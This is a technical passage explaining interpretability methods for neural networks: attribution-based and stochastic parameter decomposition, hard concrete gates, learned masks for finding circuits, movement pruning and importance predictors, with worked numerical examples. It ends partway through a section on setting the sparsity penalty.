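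These two losses allow a useless solution in which one component equals the whole network and the others are zero. The sum would be correct, and selecting just that component would reproduce every output. APD therefore adds a penalty on complex components. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a strength called a singular value, and its rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. Rank changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. APD instead penalises the sum of the singular values raised to a power p between 0 and 1. With p = ½, two singular values of 1 give a penalty of 2, while a single value of 2 gives about 1.4, so the penalty favours components with fewer pieces. It applies only to the components selected on the current input.

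One test case is a small network that passes five input features through two neurons. Each column of its weight matrix corresponds to one feature. APD should find five components, each a matrix with one of these columns and zeros everywhere else. They add up to the original matrix, each has rank one, and an input with a single active feature needs only one of them.

The k selected components can reproduce the output without reflecting how the original network works. In a counterexample from Braun and colleagues, most components are specialist networks, each good at one kind of input and unrelated to the original's workings. One further component equals θ* minus the sum of the specialists, which makes the total correct. A single specialist then reproduces the output on its own inputs. Ruling this out would require that the unselected components can be removed by any amount and in any combination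 without changing the output. APD doesn't check this directly but approximates the check with the gradient scores, which saturation can make inaccurate. If a needed component gets a score of zero, APD leaves it out, and training may push the selected components to do its computation instead.

The value of k causes a different problem. Different inputs need different numbers of components, so APD uses a rule called batch top-k, which sets a total for each batch and selects the highest scores across all its inputs. In one test, 100 features each had a 1% chance of being active, so inputs had one active feature on average. With k = 1 and batches of 256 inputs, APD selects 256 components per batch. The number of active features also averages 256 but typically varies by about 16 either way, so roughly half the batches have more active features than selected components. This encourages one component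 to handle two features. Braun and colleagues mostly used k = 1.28 instead, which selects about 328 components per batch. That is almost always enough, but the average batch has about 70 fewer active features than that, and APD uses the extra components by spreading one feature's computation over several.

Braun and colleagues could choose these values sensibly because they had designed the task and knew how many features were active. Nobody knows how many components a language model should use on an average input, so researchers would have to guess k. Braun and colleagues also tried replacing the top-k rule with a penalty on the scores, but the penalty worked less well in early experiments, and they did not identify why.

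Bushnaq and colleagues proposed stochastic parameter decomposition as a successor to APD, whose main faults, they write, include the choice of k, the gradient scores and the memory use. Every APD component is as large as the network, so 10,000 components for a model with 67 million parameters would take 670 billion numbers. Stochastic parameter decomposition saves most of that memory by using rank-one components, and it replaces both the gradient formula and the top-k rule with a trained importance function. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, describe another descendant of APD, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which reconstructs gradients instead of weights but still keeps only the top k.

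## Learning one mask for a whole task

The fixed formulas score the components first and leave a separate rule to choose among them. A learned mask combines the two steps. Gradient descent adjusts every mask value at once while the network runs with those values in place, so whether a component survives depends on which others are already off. The natural quantity to minimise, averaged over the inputs for the task, is

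loss of the masked network + λ · (number of components kept)

### Why a count has no slope

Gradient descent relies on how the number of kept components changes when a mask value moves slightly. Moving a mask value from 0.80 to 0.79 does not change this number. It changes only when a mask value reaches exactly 0, where it jumps by 1. Everywhere else its slope is zero, so its gradient does not move any mask value towards 0. There are also far too many combinations of components to try them all.

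Summing the mask values instead of counting the nonzero ones gives a gradient, but it penalizes a mask of 0.5 half as much as a mask of 1. Training can then leave many components partly on instead of removing any.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, make the masks random instead. (The L0 norm is the number of non-zero entries in a list.) Suppose a gate is on with probability π and off otherwise. The expected number of open gates is the sum of the π values, which changes smoothly. For a single component whose removal does harm h, the expected total is

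(1 − π) · h + λ · π

with slope λ − h. Gradient descent therefore raises π to 1 if the harm exceeds λ and lowers it to 0 if not, which is the same rule as for minimising the count directly.

The expected loss averages over every combination of open and closed gates. With many components there are too many combinations to compute, so training has to sample them. Each sampled gate is either 0 or 1, and a tiny change in π almost never changes which, so the loss on a sampled run has no slope with respect to π. Louizos and colleagues discuss three existing workarounds. One estimates the slope from many sampled outcomes, but the estimates are very noisy. Another, the straight-through estimator, ignores the on-off step when computing gradients, which biases them. The third replaces the coin flip with a random number between 0 and 1 that varies smoothly with π, but this number is never exactly 0,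 so no component is fully off.

### The hard concrete gate

Their solution is a random number that varies smoothly but is often exactly 0 or 1. Each gate has one trainable value, log α, which controls how likely the gate is to be open. All gates share three fixed settings: a temperature β = 2/3 and stretch limits γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1. On each training step, a gate gets its value z as follows.

1. Draw u at random, uniformly between 0 and 1.
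2. Compute s = sigmoid((log(u/(1 − u)) + log α)/β), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
3. Stretch the result beyond 0 and 1: s̄ = s · (ζ − γ) + γ, which here is 1.2s − 0.1.
4. Clip it back: z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

With log α = 0, a draw of u = 0.5 gives z = 0.5. A draw of 0.3 gives s = 0.22 and z = 0.16. A draw of 0.1 gives s = 0.04, which stretches to −0.06, so clipping sets the gate to exactly 0. All the randomness comes from u, which doesn't depend on log α. For any given draw, z is therefore a deterministic function of log α, with a nonzero slope wherever z is strictly between 0 and 1.

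The penalty is the probability that the gate is non-zero. The gate is open when s̄ > 0, which means s > 0.1/1.2, or 1/12. Undoing the sigmoid turns this into a condition on the draw:

log(u/(1 − u)) > β · log(1/11) − log α = −1.60 − log α

For a uniform u, the probability that log(u/(1 − u)) exceeds a number t is sigmoid(−t). So

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log α − β · log(−γ/ζ)) = sigmoid(log α + 1.60)

This probability is about 0.83 when log α is 0 and about 0.20 when log α is −3. Its sum over all the gates is the expected number of components that are at least partly on, and the training loss includes that sum multiplied by λ.

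| log α | Gate exactly 0 | Gate in between | Gate exactly 1 | P(z ≠ 0) | Fixed gate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1 |

When clipping sets a gate to 0 or 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to that gate's log α is zero on that run. A gate with log α = −3 still falls between 0 and 1 on 19% of draws, so training can restore a nearly removed component if that lowers the loss.

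The noise also discourages half-on components. For example, if the output is min(1, A + B) and A and B both equal 1, fixed masks of 0.5 on each would preserve the output without removing either one. If both gates are random with log α = 0, their sum falls below 1 on about 47% of draws and the output drops. Fully opening one gate prevents this, and the penalty can then close the other.

### From random gates to a fixed mask

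Nobody wants a pruned network that changes at random from run to run. After training, Louizos and colleagues therefore drop the noise and use

ẑ = min(1, max(0, sigmoid(log α) · (ζ − γ) + γ))

which is exactly 0 when log α is below −2.40 and exactly 1 when it is above 2.40.

The final network differs slightly from the one that training optimised. A gate with log α just below −2.40 ends up closed, but it was at least partly open on 31% of training draws. Even if 10,000 unwanted components all reach log α = −5, about 320 of their gates are at least partly open on any one draw. The retained components may have come to rely on these contributions, which the final network lacks.

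Some gates end training between 0 and 1. For compression, a gate of 0.6 on a weight just makes the weight smaller, but a circuit must either include or exclude each component, so researchers must round the gates. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) trains hard concrete masks on a model's weights, then uses a threshold to round each mask value to 0 or 1. Lepori's (2023) toolkit, *NeuroSurgeon*, includes soft masks as an alternative to random gates. These harden gradually during training, which leaves less rounding to do at the end.

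### Masks on a frozen network

Louizos and colleagues trained the weights and the gates together. Researchers who want to find out how an existing network works freeze its weights and train only the gates. Cao, Sanh and Rush did this for language tasks in 2021. Bhaskar and colleagues did it for connections in 2024, and a team at OpenAI did it in 2025 for models it had trained to have very few weights.

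| | Subnetwork probing | Edge Pruning | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks apply to | weights, neurons or whole matrices | connections | neurons and other single channels |
| Replacement | zero | value from an altered prompt | mean over the pretraining text |
| Gate | hard concrete | hard concrete | hard step |
| Training loss | error on labels + expected count | KL divergence + term for a target size | cross-entropy on the task + count |
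| Model | BERT-base | GPT-2 small and CodeLlama-13B | small models of Python code |
| Circuit size | given only layer by layer | about 400 of 32,000 connections for IOI | 12 nodes and 9 connections for closing a string |

#### Subnetwork probing

Probing means training a small classifier on a network's activations to see whether they contain some property, such as each word's part of speech. But the classifier may learn the task on its own. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, search instead for a part of the network that already does the task. They put hard concrete gates on 72 weight matrices in BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters. In their main experiments, each gate covers one neuron's weights in a matrix, for a total of about 55,000 gates. A closed gate sets its weights to zero. The loss is the error on labelled examples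 plus λ times the average probability that a gate is open. λ stays at 0 for the first quarter of training, rises steadily over the next half, then stays at its maximum.

The subnetworks scored 93.4% on part-of-speech tagging and 86.9% on dependency parsing, the task of identifying which words in a sentence depend on which. A conventional probe with one hidden layer scored 90.3% and 76.7%. The pressure to remove neurons was mild, with λ at most 1. Raising that maximum to 125 cut the subnetworks' scores to 84.9% and 74.5%.

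Cao and colleagues still train a simple output classifier alongside the gates, so these scores don't come from the masks alone. When Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to circuits, they dropped the classifier and applied the masks to activations instead of weights. Each mask blends a component's normal activation with its activation on the altered prompt.

#### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the gates on connections. Let yⱼ be the output of component j on the original prompt and ỹⱼ its output on the altered one. Component i then receives

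Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · ỹⱼ ]

Each component now receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the network has to store all of those outputs separately instead of keeping one running total. This takes more memory than masking whole components.

The loss is the KL divergence from the intact model plus a term for the share of connections removed, s, compared with a target t:

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

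Training also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂, in the direction that increases the loss, so the pressure to remove connections grows for as long as s is below the target. The target rises gradually from 0 over most of the run. Bhaskar and colleagues sometimes set it above 1, which s cannot reach, so the pressure continues. When they used gates only on connections, training stalled with too many gates still open, so they added a gate for each component that can close all its outgoing connections at once.

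Unlike the formula above, their published gate formula multiplies the noise by 2/3 and leaves log α unscaled. At log α = 0, this makes a gate non-zero with probability 0.97 instead of 0.83, so log α values from the two versions are not comparable.

For the final rounding, the method takes the average of all the masks as the share to keep, then searches for the threshold that keeps that share. The threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. On a version of the IOI task with 30 sentence templates, the method found a circuit with 1.2% of GPT-2 small's connections, about 400, that matched the model as closely as an ACDC circuit more than 2.5 times its size. On two small networks compiled from known programs, it recovered the true circuit exactly.

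The largest test had CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters and about 3.9 million connections, evaluate logical expressions such as "(True and False) or True". When the prompt gave only an instruction, the circuit had 1,041 connections and scored 79.25%, against 82% for the whole model. With worked examples instead, the circuit had 1,464 connections and scored 87.25%, against 89.25%. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on only about 90% of individual questions, so they are less like the model than their similar scores suggest. Because each question has only two possible answers, a circuit could also get some right by a different computation from the model's.

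Bhaskar and colleagues also ran the method from 12 random starting points on each of three GPT-2 tasks. The circuits had very similar sizes and KL divergences, but any two of them overlapped by only 0.5 to 0.7, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share roughly 67% to 82% of their connections. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that some connections are redundant.

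As a further check, they removed single connections from both the circuit and the whole model. Connections that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. Some connections mattered a little to the circuit but not at all to the model, as expected if the model has backups that the mask left out.

#### Weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* applies learned masks to models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is non-zero. A hand-set rule keeps the models sparse by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. The masks are learned after training, with the weights frozen. Each mask covers one node, which is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a channel through which a layer reads from or writes to the rest of the network. When a node is removed, its activation is fixed at its mean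 over the pretraining text, on every prompt and at every word position.

In these masks, each node has a trainable number between −1 and 1, which a step function turns into 0 or 1 without random sampling. The step function has no useful slope, so the backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid instead. This is a version of the biased shortcut that Louizos and colleagues wanted to avoid, but it keeps every mask value at exactly 0 or 1 during training. The OpenAI team also tried pruning with hard concrete gates and could not get better results.

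The loss is the cross-entropy on the task plus a small multiple of the number of nodes kept. After training, the team searches for the number of nodes that gives a loss of exactly 0.15. The reduced network's predictions are often too confident or not confident enough, so the team also fits a scale and a shift to the network's final logits, though it says it is unsure whether this is principled.

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and a person can follow it from start to finish. Two neurons detect the opening quotation mark and its kind, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string. Across the team's 20 tasks, circuits in a weight-sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of circuits in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. The pruning method was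 the same for both, so the difference comes from the models.

To get such small circuits, the team tuned the pruning settings separately for every combination of model and task, using 256 runs for each. The early runs gave poor results. The team also removed leftover nodes by hand from the circuits they went on to interpret.

By 2026, researchers were also fitting masks to learned components. Bushnaq and colleagues optimise a separate set of importance values to isolate the rank-one components that produce a specific behaviour.

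### When the weights train too

Movement pruning makes a model smaller, and it changes the weights while choosing which to keep. *Movement Pruning* (Sanh, Wolf and Rush, 2020) applies it during fine-tuning, when a general model trains further on one task. Fine-tuning barely changes most weights, so magnitude pruning at this stage mostly removes weights that were already small before the model saw the task.

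Each weight W therefore gets a score S, and the network runs with only the top-scoring weights. Gradients pass straight through the selection step, so the scores of removed weights keep changing and those weights can return. Up to a constant, the score after training is

S = −Σ (∂L/∂W) · W

summed over training steps. Each term is the first-order estimate of how much the loss L would rise if W became zero. It is positive when gradient descent is moving the weight away from zero. A weight of 0.5 with slope 1 is shrinking and adds −0.5 to its score, while a weight of 0.05 with slope −1 is growing and adds +0.05. Movement pruning would favour the smaller weight here, and magnitude pruning the larger.

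Sanh and colleagues pruned BERT until only 3% of the weights in its main layers, about 2.6 million, remained. On a question-answering test where the full model scores 88.1, magnitude pruning scored 54.5, hard concrete gates 73.3 and movement pruning 76.3. A softer version of movement pruning, which uses a threshold and a sparsity penalty instead of keeping a fixed share of the weights, scored 79.9. But magnitude pruning did best when more than 70% of the weights remained.

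*MaskLLM* (2024) learns masks for large language models under N:M sparsity, which allows at most N non-zero weights in every group of M neighbouring weights. In the 2:4 pattern, at least two of every four weights are zero, which in theory lets some GPUs multiply matrices up to twice as fast. *MaskLLM* argues that a small calibration sample, such as the 128 passages Wanda uses, can't represent everything a large language model has learned. It therefore trains the masks end to end on large datasets, and it can transfer a pattern learned for one task to another.

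Both methods aim for a small network that performs well. Movement pruning keeps training BERT's weights while removing most of them, so the 3% that remain have new values. The pruned network's score shows that a sparse network can do the task, but not that the original model did it with those weights. Circuit methods freeze the weights, which at least ensures that each retained component gives the same output as in the original network when it receives the same inputs.

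### One mask for many inputs

A learned mask is the same for every input, so it has to keep the components that any large group of inputs needs. Suppose a task has ten equally common kinds of prompt, and each kind needs five components shared by all kinds and five of its own. Any one prompt needs only 10 components, but a mask that preserves the output on all of them must keep 55. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the mask instead drops components that some prompts need. If removing any one specialised component raises the loss by 0.5 on its own kind of prompt, the average loss rises by only 0.05, so a penalty of 0.1 per component removes all 50 specialised components.

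CodeLlama's two circuits for logical expressions, one for each style of prompt, show the effect on a real model. They have 1,041 and 1,464 connections, with 653 in common, so a single mask that kept both circuits would keep 1,852 connections, well above what either style needs. The shared connections alone scored 72.5% on instruction prompts and 68.25% on prompts with examples, so each style also needs connections outside the shared set.

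A mask also describes what a component does on only one task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Even in the string-closing circuit, the main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9.

### Fitted to one ablation

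Training a mask finds the set of components that works best when everything else takes one particular replacement value, and the usual faithfulness score measures the output under that same ablation. Testing on new prompts only partly solves this problem. Bhaskar and colleagues trained their IOI masks on 200 prompts and tested them on about 36,000 others, which guards against memorising the prompts, but the removed connections still carried signals from altered prompts, as in training.

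In one of the OpenAI team's tasks, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so replacement values taken from the other prompt preserve the name. A mask can then remove the part of the network that copies the name, even though the model needs it. In early experiments, these replacements made good scores easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying, and the team used mean values instead.

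Choosing which components to switch off can also produce abilities that the network never learned. Cao and colleagues trained masks on a copy of BERT with all its weights reset to random values, and the resulting subnetworks still tagged 71.5% of words correctly, though the classifier on top accounts for some of that. The subnetworks scored 39.8% on parsing, compared with 86.9% for the trained model. The risk that a mask creates the ability being measured therefore depends on the task, and comparing the results with those from a random network gives some idea of how large it is.

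For the cancelling pair, y = x + 3x − 3x, training will favour closing both gates. The output is then still correct, but opening either gate alone would make it wrong. Random gates offer some protection, because at log α = −3 exactly one of the two is open on about 32% of draws, which raises the loss. Training can avoid that loss by lowering log α further. At −8, each gate opens on fewer than 2 draws in 1,000, so draws with exactly one gate open almost never occur.

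## Training a predictor of importance for each input

Fitting a separate mask to each prompt would avoid the compromises of a shared mask, but it takes too many training steps. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues usually needed a few hundred steps per prompt to fit importance values to a single behaviour, even from a good starting point. Their main training run used 25.6 million passages of text, so fitting each passage separately would have taken billions of steps.

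Measuring importance directly would take even longer, because a complete test has to run the model on each input with every combination of ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues split their language model into 38,912 subcomponents, which have 2³⁸⁹¹² on-off combinations, a number with about 11,700 digits. Allowing partial ablations makes the number of combinations infinite.

An importance predictor is a function that takes the network's activations on an input and outputs an importance value for every component. Gradient descent trains this function once, and the computation spent on training is shared across all inputs. Scoring a new input then takes only one run of the function.

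### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains the predictor and the subcomponents together. It defines a subcomponent's causal importance, g, by how far one can ablate it on a given input without changing the output. A subcomponent with a g of 0 can be ablated by any amount, one with a g of 0.95 by up to 5%, and one with a g of 1 not at all.

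Each weight matrix W starts with a fixed number of subcomponents, which can exceed its number of rows or columns. Each training step works as follows.

1. Run the intact network on a batch of inputs. Record its outputs and the activation vector a that enters each weight matrix.
2. For each subcomponent uvᵀ, compute the single number v·a and feed it to that subcomponent's predictor, which outputs g.
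3. Draw a random number r for each subcomponent, uniformly between 0 and 1, and set its mask to m = g + (1 − g)r.
4. Replace each weight matrix with the sum of its masked subcomponents, Σ m·uvᵀ, and run the network again on the same inputs.
5. Measure the distance between the two outputs. This is the stochastic reconstruction loss, which uses KL divergence for language models and can use squared error for other networks.
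6. Adjust the subcomponents and the predictors to reduce this loss, together with a sparsity penalty on g and the squared difference between W and the unmasked sum of its subcomponents.

If g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.6. If g = 1, the mask is always 1.

| Causal importance g | Mask at r = 0 | Mask at r = 0.5 | Mask at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
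| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

SPD aims to keep the output approximately the same for every possible set of r values. No training run can test them all, so SPD samples them. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one random set per step was enough.

Gradients reach the predictor through the formula for m, whose slope with respect to g is 1 − r. At r = 0.5, raising g by 0.01 raises the mask by 0.005. If a higher mask would bring the output closer to the original, gradient descent raises g. Subcomponents with g = 0 also receive gradients, because their masks are almost never exactly 0. In Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, gradients reached only the top k components, so they could not directly correct the wrongful omission of a component on that input.

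Randomly masking all the subcomponents at once makes the loss noisy. SPD therefore adds a second reconstruction loss, which masks the subcomponents of one weight matrix at a time, leaves the other matrices intact, and still compares the final outputs. This requires an extra run of the network for every matrix.

### Why g sets a range and is not the mask

Using g itself as the mask would test only one ablation per input. The cancelling pair, y = x + 3x − 3x, shows what that test misses. With masks m₁ and m₂ on the two cancelling components, the output is wrong by 3x(m₁ − m₂). For x = 1, the average squared errors are:

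| Importances of the pair | Error if g is the mask | Error with random masks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

When g is used directly as the mask, training can label both components unimportant without increasing the error. Random masks usually scale the two components by different amounts, so their effects no longer cancel. If both have the same importance g, the average error is 1.5(1 − g)², and gradient descent raises both values unless the sparsity penalty outweighs this error.

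The hard concrete gates used for learned masks are also random, but training can remove that randomness by closing the gates firmly. In SPD, the random range is widest at g = 0 and narrows only as g rises.

For the redundant pair, y = max(A, B), labelling both components unimportant lowers the output from 1 to an average of 2/3. Labelling either one important restores the output to 1. A component can therefore be causally important even though ablating it alone leaves the output the same. Bushnaq and colleagues note this for networks that repair themselves.

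An example from the 2026 language model shows how much the choice of masks matters. Bushnaq and colleagues fitted importance values to the prompt "< u , v", which the model completes with a closing angle bracket. When they used the fitted values directly as masks, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict the bracket. The prediction failed completely when an optimiser chose other masks from the permitted ranges.

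Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that adding a loss with g as the mask makes near-perfect reconstruction on that measure trivial, but doing so doesn't show that the decomposition captures more of the original computation. They leave this loss out of their main training run and use the measure only for monitoring.

Training with random masks still requires a sparsity penalty. Setting every g to 1 reproduces the original output, and lowering g can only introduce errors. Even when a subcomponent has no effect, only the penalty pushes its g down, because the reconstruction loss is the same for every value of g.

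### A predictor that reads one number

SPD's predictors are very small. Each one passes v·a through a hidden layer, usually of 16 neurons, and combines the results into one number:

g = clip(w₂ · GELU(w₁(v·a) + b₁) + b₂)

GELU is a smooth nonlinear function, and clip sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With 16 hidden neurons, the predictor has 49 trainable parameters per subcomponent.

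Clipping lets g reach exactly 0 or 1, but the clipped function's slope is zero outside that range, so a predictor whose output falls below 0 could get stuck there. SPD therefore uses a slope of 0.01 below 0, which allows slightly negative masks. The 2026 work found that negative masks made training unstable. Its version keeps the mask at 0 and uses the slope only when computing gradients, and only for updates that would raise g. This largely stopped a strong sparsity penalty from splitting a single large component into too many pieces, as happened in SPD.

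v·a measures how strongly the current activations engage a subcomponent. If it is 0, the subcomponent contributes u · 0 = 0, so removing it changes nothing. In small networks with a few independent input features, v·a can be enough to predict importance. But a large v·a doesn't prove that the subcomponent matters, because a later layer may suppress its effect. The predictor has no information about later layers, so Bushnaq and colleagues expected that it might assign some subcomponents unnecessarily high importance.

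A predictor that reads one position at a time also has difficulty with text. It must give two occurrences of a word equal importance if their activations at a matrix are the same. In Christensen and Smith's example, "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows "manager".

### The first transformers

In November 2025, Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer in front of the predictors, so the importance of a subcomponent at one word could depend on other words. On sequences of 1,024 tokens, training ran at 6 steps per second, compared with 9 for SPD's single-number predictors.

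The method was tested on a toy transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLP layers. The model received a sequence of 64 tokens in which a marker token appeared twice, once at a random position and once at the end, and had to output the token that followed the first marker. This takes two steps. The first head records, at the position after the first marker, that the previous token was a marker. The second head then uses this record to attend from the final marker to that position and copy the token there. Researchers call a head that does this copying an induction head.

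The decomposition recovered both steps. Christensen and Smith allowed 100 subcomponents per matrix. The query and key matrices in both layers and the value matrix in the first layer used only one each, and these were active mostly at the expected positions. The value matrix in the second layer used 11, with about five active at a time on the token that the model copies. Christensen and Smith explain that this matrix has to distinguish 128 possible tokens, which takes more than one direction.

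The masked network's output also closely matched the original's, with a KL divergence of about 0.0001. But Christensen and Smith measured this with g as the mask, and they had included that same loss in training because it is less noisy than the random version, so the match is weaker evidence than a match under new random masks would be. The attention pattern in the second layer was nearly the same as the original's (a divergence of 0.002), but the pattern in the first layer differed more (0.385). Training used only the prediction at the final token, so some of the first-layer difference may be at positions that don't affect the answer.

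Christensen and Smith also applied SPD to GPT-2 small, but on only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Here the predictors read the whole activation vector at one position, without the attention layer. They found 96 active subcomponents. Three in the first MLP layer were each specific to part of an athlete's name ("obe", "Bryant" or "Woods"). Suppressing one athlete's directions in the original weights made the correct sport much less likely for that athlete and had little effect on the other sentence. The edited model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

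A decomposition based on only two sentences can easily reach a solution that GPT-2 itself doesn't use, because there is no other text to rule it out. For example, the last layer could contain a few new subcomponents that write "golf" or "basketball" directly into the output, and others that cancel them so that the weights still add up correctly. Christensen and Smith often saw signs of such solutions, with extra active subcomponents in the last layer and very few elsewhere.

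The remedy was to replace a random subset of layers with masked subcomponents at each step and leave the other layers intact. The other parts that an invented mechanism depends on may then be missing, and the mechanism may clash with the original weights. The suppression test also provides independent evidence, because it edits the original model rather than the decomposed one. It shows that the three directions affect the two facts, but not that SPD can decompose GPT-2's general behaviour.

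### One large predictor for every layer

The 2026 successor to SPD, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's masks but uses one shared transformer to predict every importance value. The language model it decomposes has four layers, each with six weight matrices. VPD first runs that model and records the activations entering all 24 matrices. For each token, the predictor compresses these 27,648 numbers to 2,048, processes them through eight layers, and outputs 38,912 importance values.

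The published dimensions give the predictor's size, apart from some small bias and normalisation terms:

| Part of the predictor | Calculation | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 27,648 × 2,048 | 56.6 |
| Attention | 8 × 4 × 2,048² | 134.2 |
| MLP layers | 8 × 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 268.4 |
| Output | 2,048 × 38,912 | 79.7 |
| Total | | about 539 |

The 24 matrices contain about 28 million weights, so the predictor is 19 times as large as the part of the model it helps to explain. The subcomponents have about 121 million parameters in total because there are more of them than are strictly necessary for the matrices. SPD's predictors, with 49 parameters each, would have totaled only 1.9 million parameters for the same number of subcomponents.

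Because the predictor reads every layer, it can give low importance to a subcomponent that responds strongly to the input but whose effect later layers suppress. Its attention is also bidirectional, so its output at one token can depend on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The language model passes information only forwards, but removing a subcomponent at an early token can change the predictions at every later token. The subcomponent's importance can therefore depend on whether the model uses its information at a later token. For example, information about an opening bracket matters more if the model will soon have to close it.

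A predictor with 539 million parameters might also be able to recognise individual texts. It could then arrive at a useless solution that matches each text to its own specialist component, as in the counterexample to Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. A predictor whose only input is a single v·a could hardly do this for whole texts.

Random masks should rule this out, however capable the predictor is. On each input, the other specialists have importance 0, so their masks can take any value between 0 and 1. Switching them partly on would disturb the output and raise the loss. Setting every r to 1 gives the original network, whatever the predictor outputs, so if the output stays the same over the whole permitted range, the predictor can't be supplying an answer that the original network lacks.

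Bushnaq and colleagues argued in 2025 that SPD should work with any kind of predictor, because the predictor is only used to choose which ablations to try, and the ablations are supposed to provide the evidence. They contrast SPD with methods that break activations into a dictionary of features. If such a method needs a very complex function to detect a feature, it is doubtful that the network itself represents that feature.

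The strength of the argument depends on which ablations training tests. The loss is never exactly zero, so some interference always remains, and a harmful combination can be so rare that random draws almost never include it. Bushnaq and colleagues ran into this problem with language models, so VPD adds masks that an optimiser chooses to cause as much damage as possible. Such tests are more important with a larger predictor, because its own limits provide less protection.

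The predictor is also a trained network, with errors of its own. Its predictions may be less reliable on text unlike its training data, and the subcomponents could be sound even where the predictions are wrong. Someone studying a single prompt can partly correct for this by fitting the importance values directly. In VPD, however, that fitting considers only subcomponents to which the predictor gave an importance above 0, so it can remove a subcomponent that the predictor wrongly kept but cannot restore one that it wrongly removed.

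The required size of the predictor is unclear. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend between half and twice as many layers as the target model, but say they have not investigated depth as thoroughly as some other settings. They also recommend making the predictor wider than the target model so that it can hold activations from every layer. They expect larger target models to need larger predictors, and suspect that a more specialised architecture than a standard transformer would be more accurate.

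### The scale reached

VPD's main run took 400,000 steps and used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the language model. It did not decompose the embedding matrices, which convert tokens to activations and back. In the table, a subcomponent is in use if its average importance at the end of training was above one millionth, and important at a token if its importance there was above 0.

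| Layer | Available | In use after training | Important at an average token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The second layer has far fewer subcomponents in use than the others, and these subcomponents interact unusually often at its neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the decomposition of this layer is partly faulty.

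Some subcomponents respond to quite specific contexts. Several in the third layer activate on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" but activate little or not at all on the same character in other text. A single mask for the whole dataset would have to keep them for every input, and a mask that depended only on the current token could not distinguish a colon in an emoticon from a colon in other text.

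Decomposing every layer of a working language model is a large step up from SPD's toy networks, but 67 million parameters is still small for a language model. The predictor also adds computation, because finding importance values for a new text requires running the original model and then the predictor, which is many times larger.

### Predictors that save computation

Engineers train importance predictors to reduce the computation needed to run a model. *Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang, Dao and colleagues, 2023) trained small networks to predict which attention heads and MLP neurons a large language model would need for the current token. The model can then skip the rest for that token, but it keeps all its weights because the next token may need different ones.

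This can work because many neurons contribute little or nothing for a given network input. A ReLU neuron, for example, outputs 0 whenever its own input is negative. Skipping it in that case doesn't change the result, and saves computation if the predictor can identify the neuron without first computing that neuron's input.

A predictor meant to speed up inference must take much less computation than it saves. An MLP layer with 768 inputs, 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs takes about 4.7 million multiplications per token. A predictor with a hidden layer of 64 neurons takes about 0.25 million. If it selects 10% of the MLP layer's neurons, computing those takes another 0.47 million, so the total is about 15% of the original. VPD's predictor could not save computation, because it is larger than the model and needs activations from a complete run of the model before it can score anything.

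Actual savings also depend on how many tokens the hardware processes together. If each token uses a random 10% of the neurons, a batch of 32 tokens uses about 97% of them, so the hardware must load nearly all the weights even though each token uses only a few. Real tokens have more neurons in common than this random example assumes, so a real batch would use fewer neurons in total.

A speed predictor only has to preserve accuracy under one ablation, in which all the skipped neurons are fully off. It can skip both halves of a cancelling pair, or keep either half of a redundant pair, without losing accuracy. It doesn't need to preserve accuracy when the skipped neurons are partly on, because the model never runs that way. Causal importance must also hold under those partial ablations, so a predictor that works well for speed can be misleading about which components the original network uses.

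## Setting the sparsity penalty

Gradient descent can find which components to keep, but somebody still has to decide how strongly training should favour removal. There are three common ways to do this:

| Method | Set by hand | Left to training |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | number of components kept | which ones |
| Weighted penalty | price of keeping a component, λ | which ones and how many |
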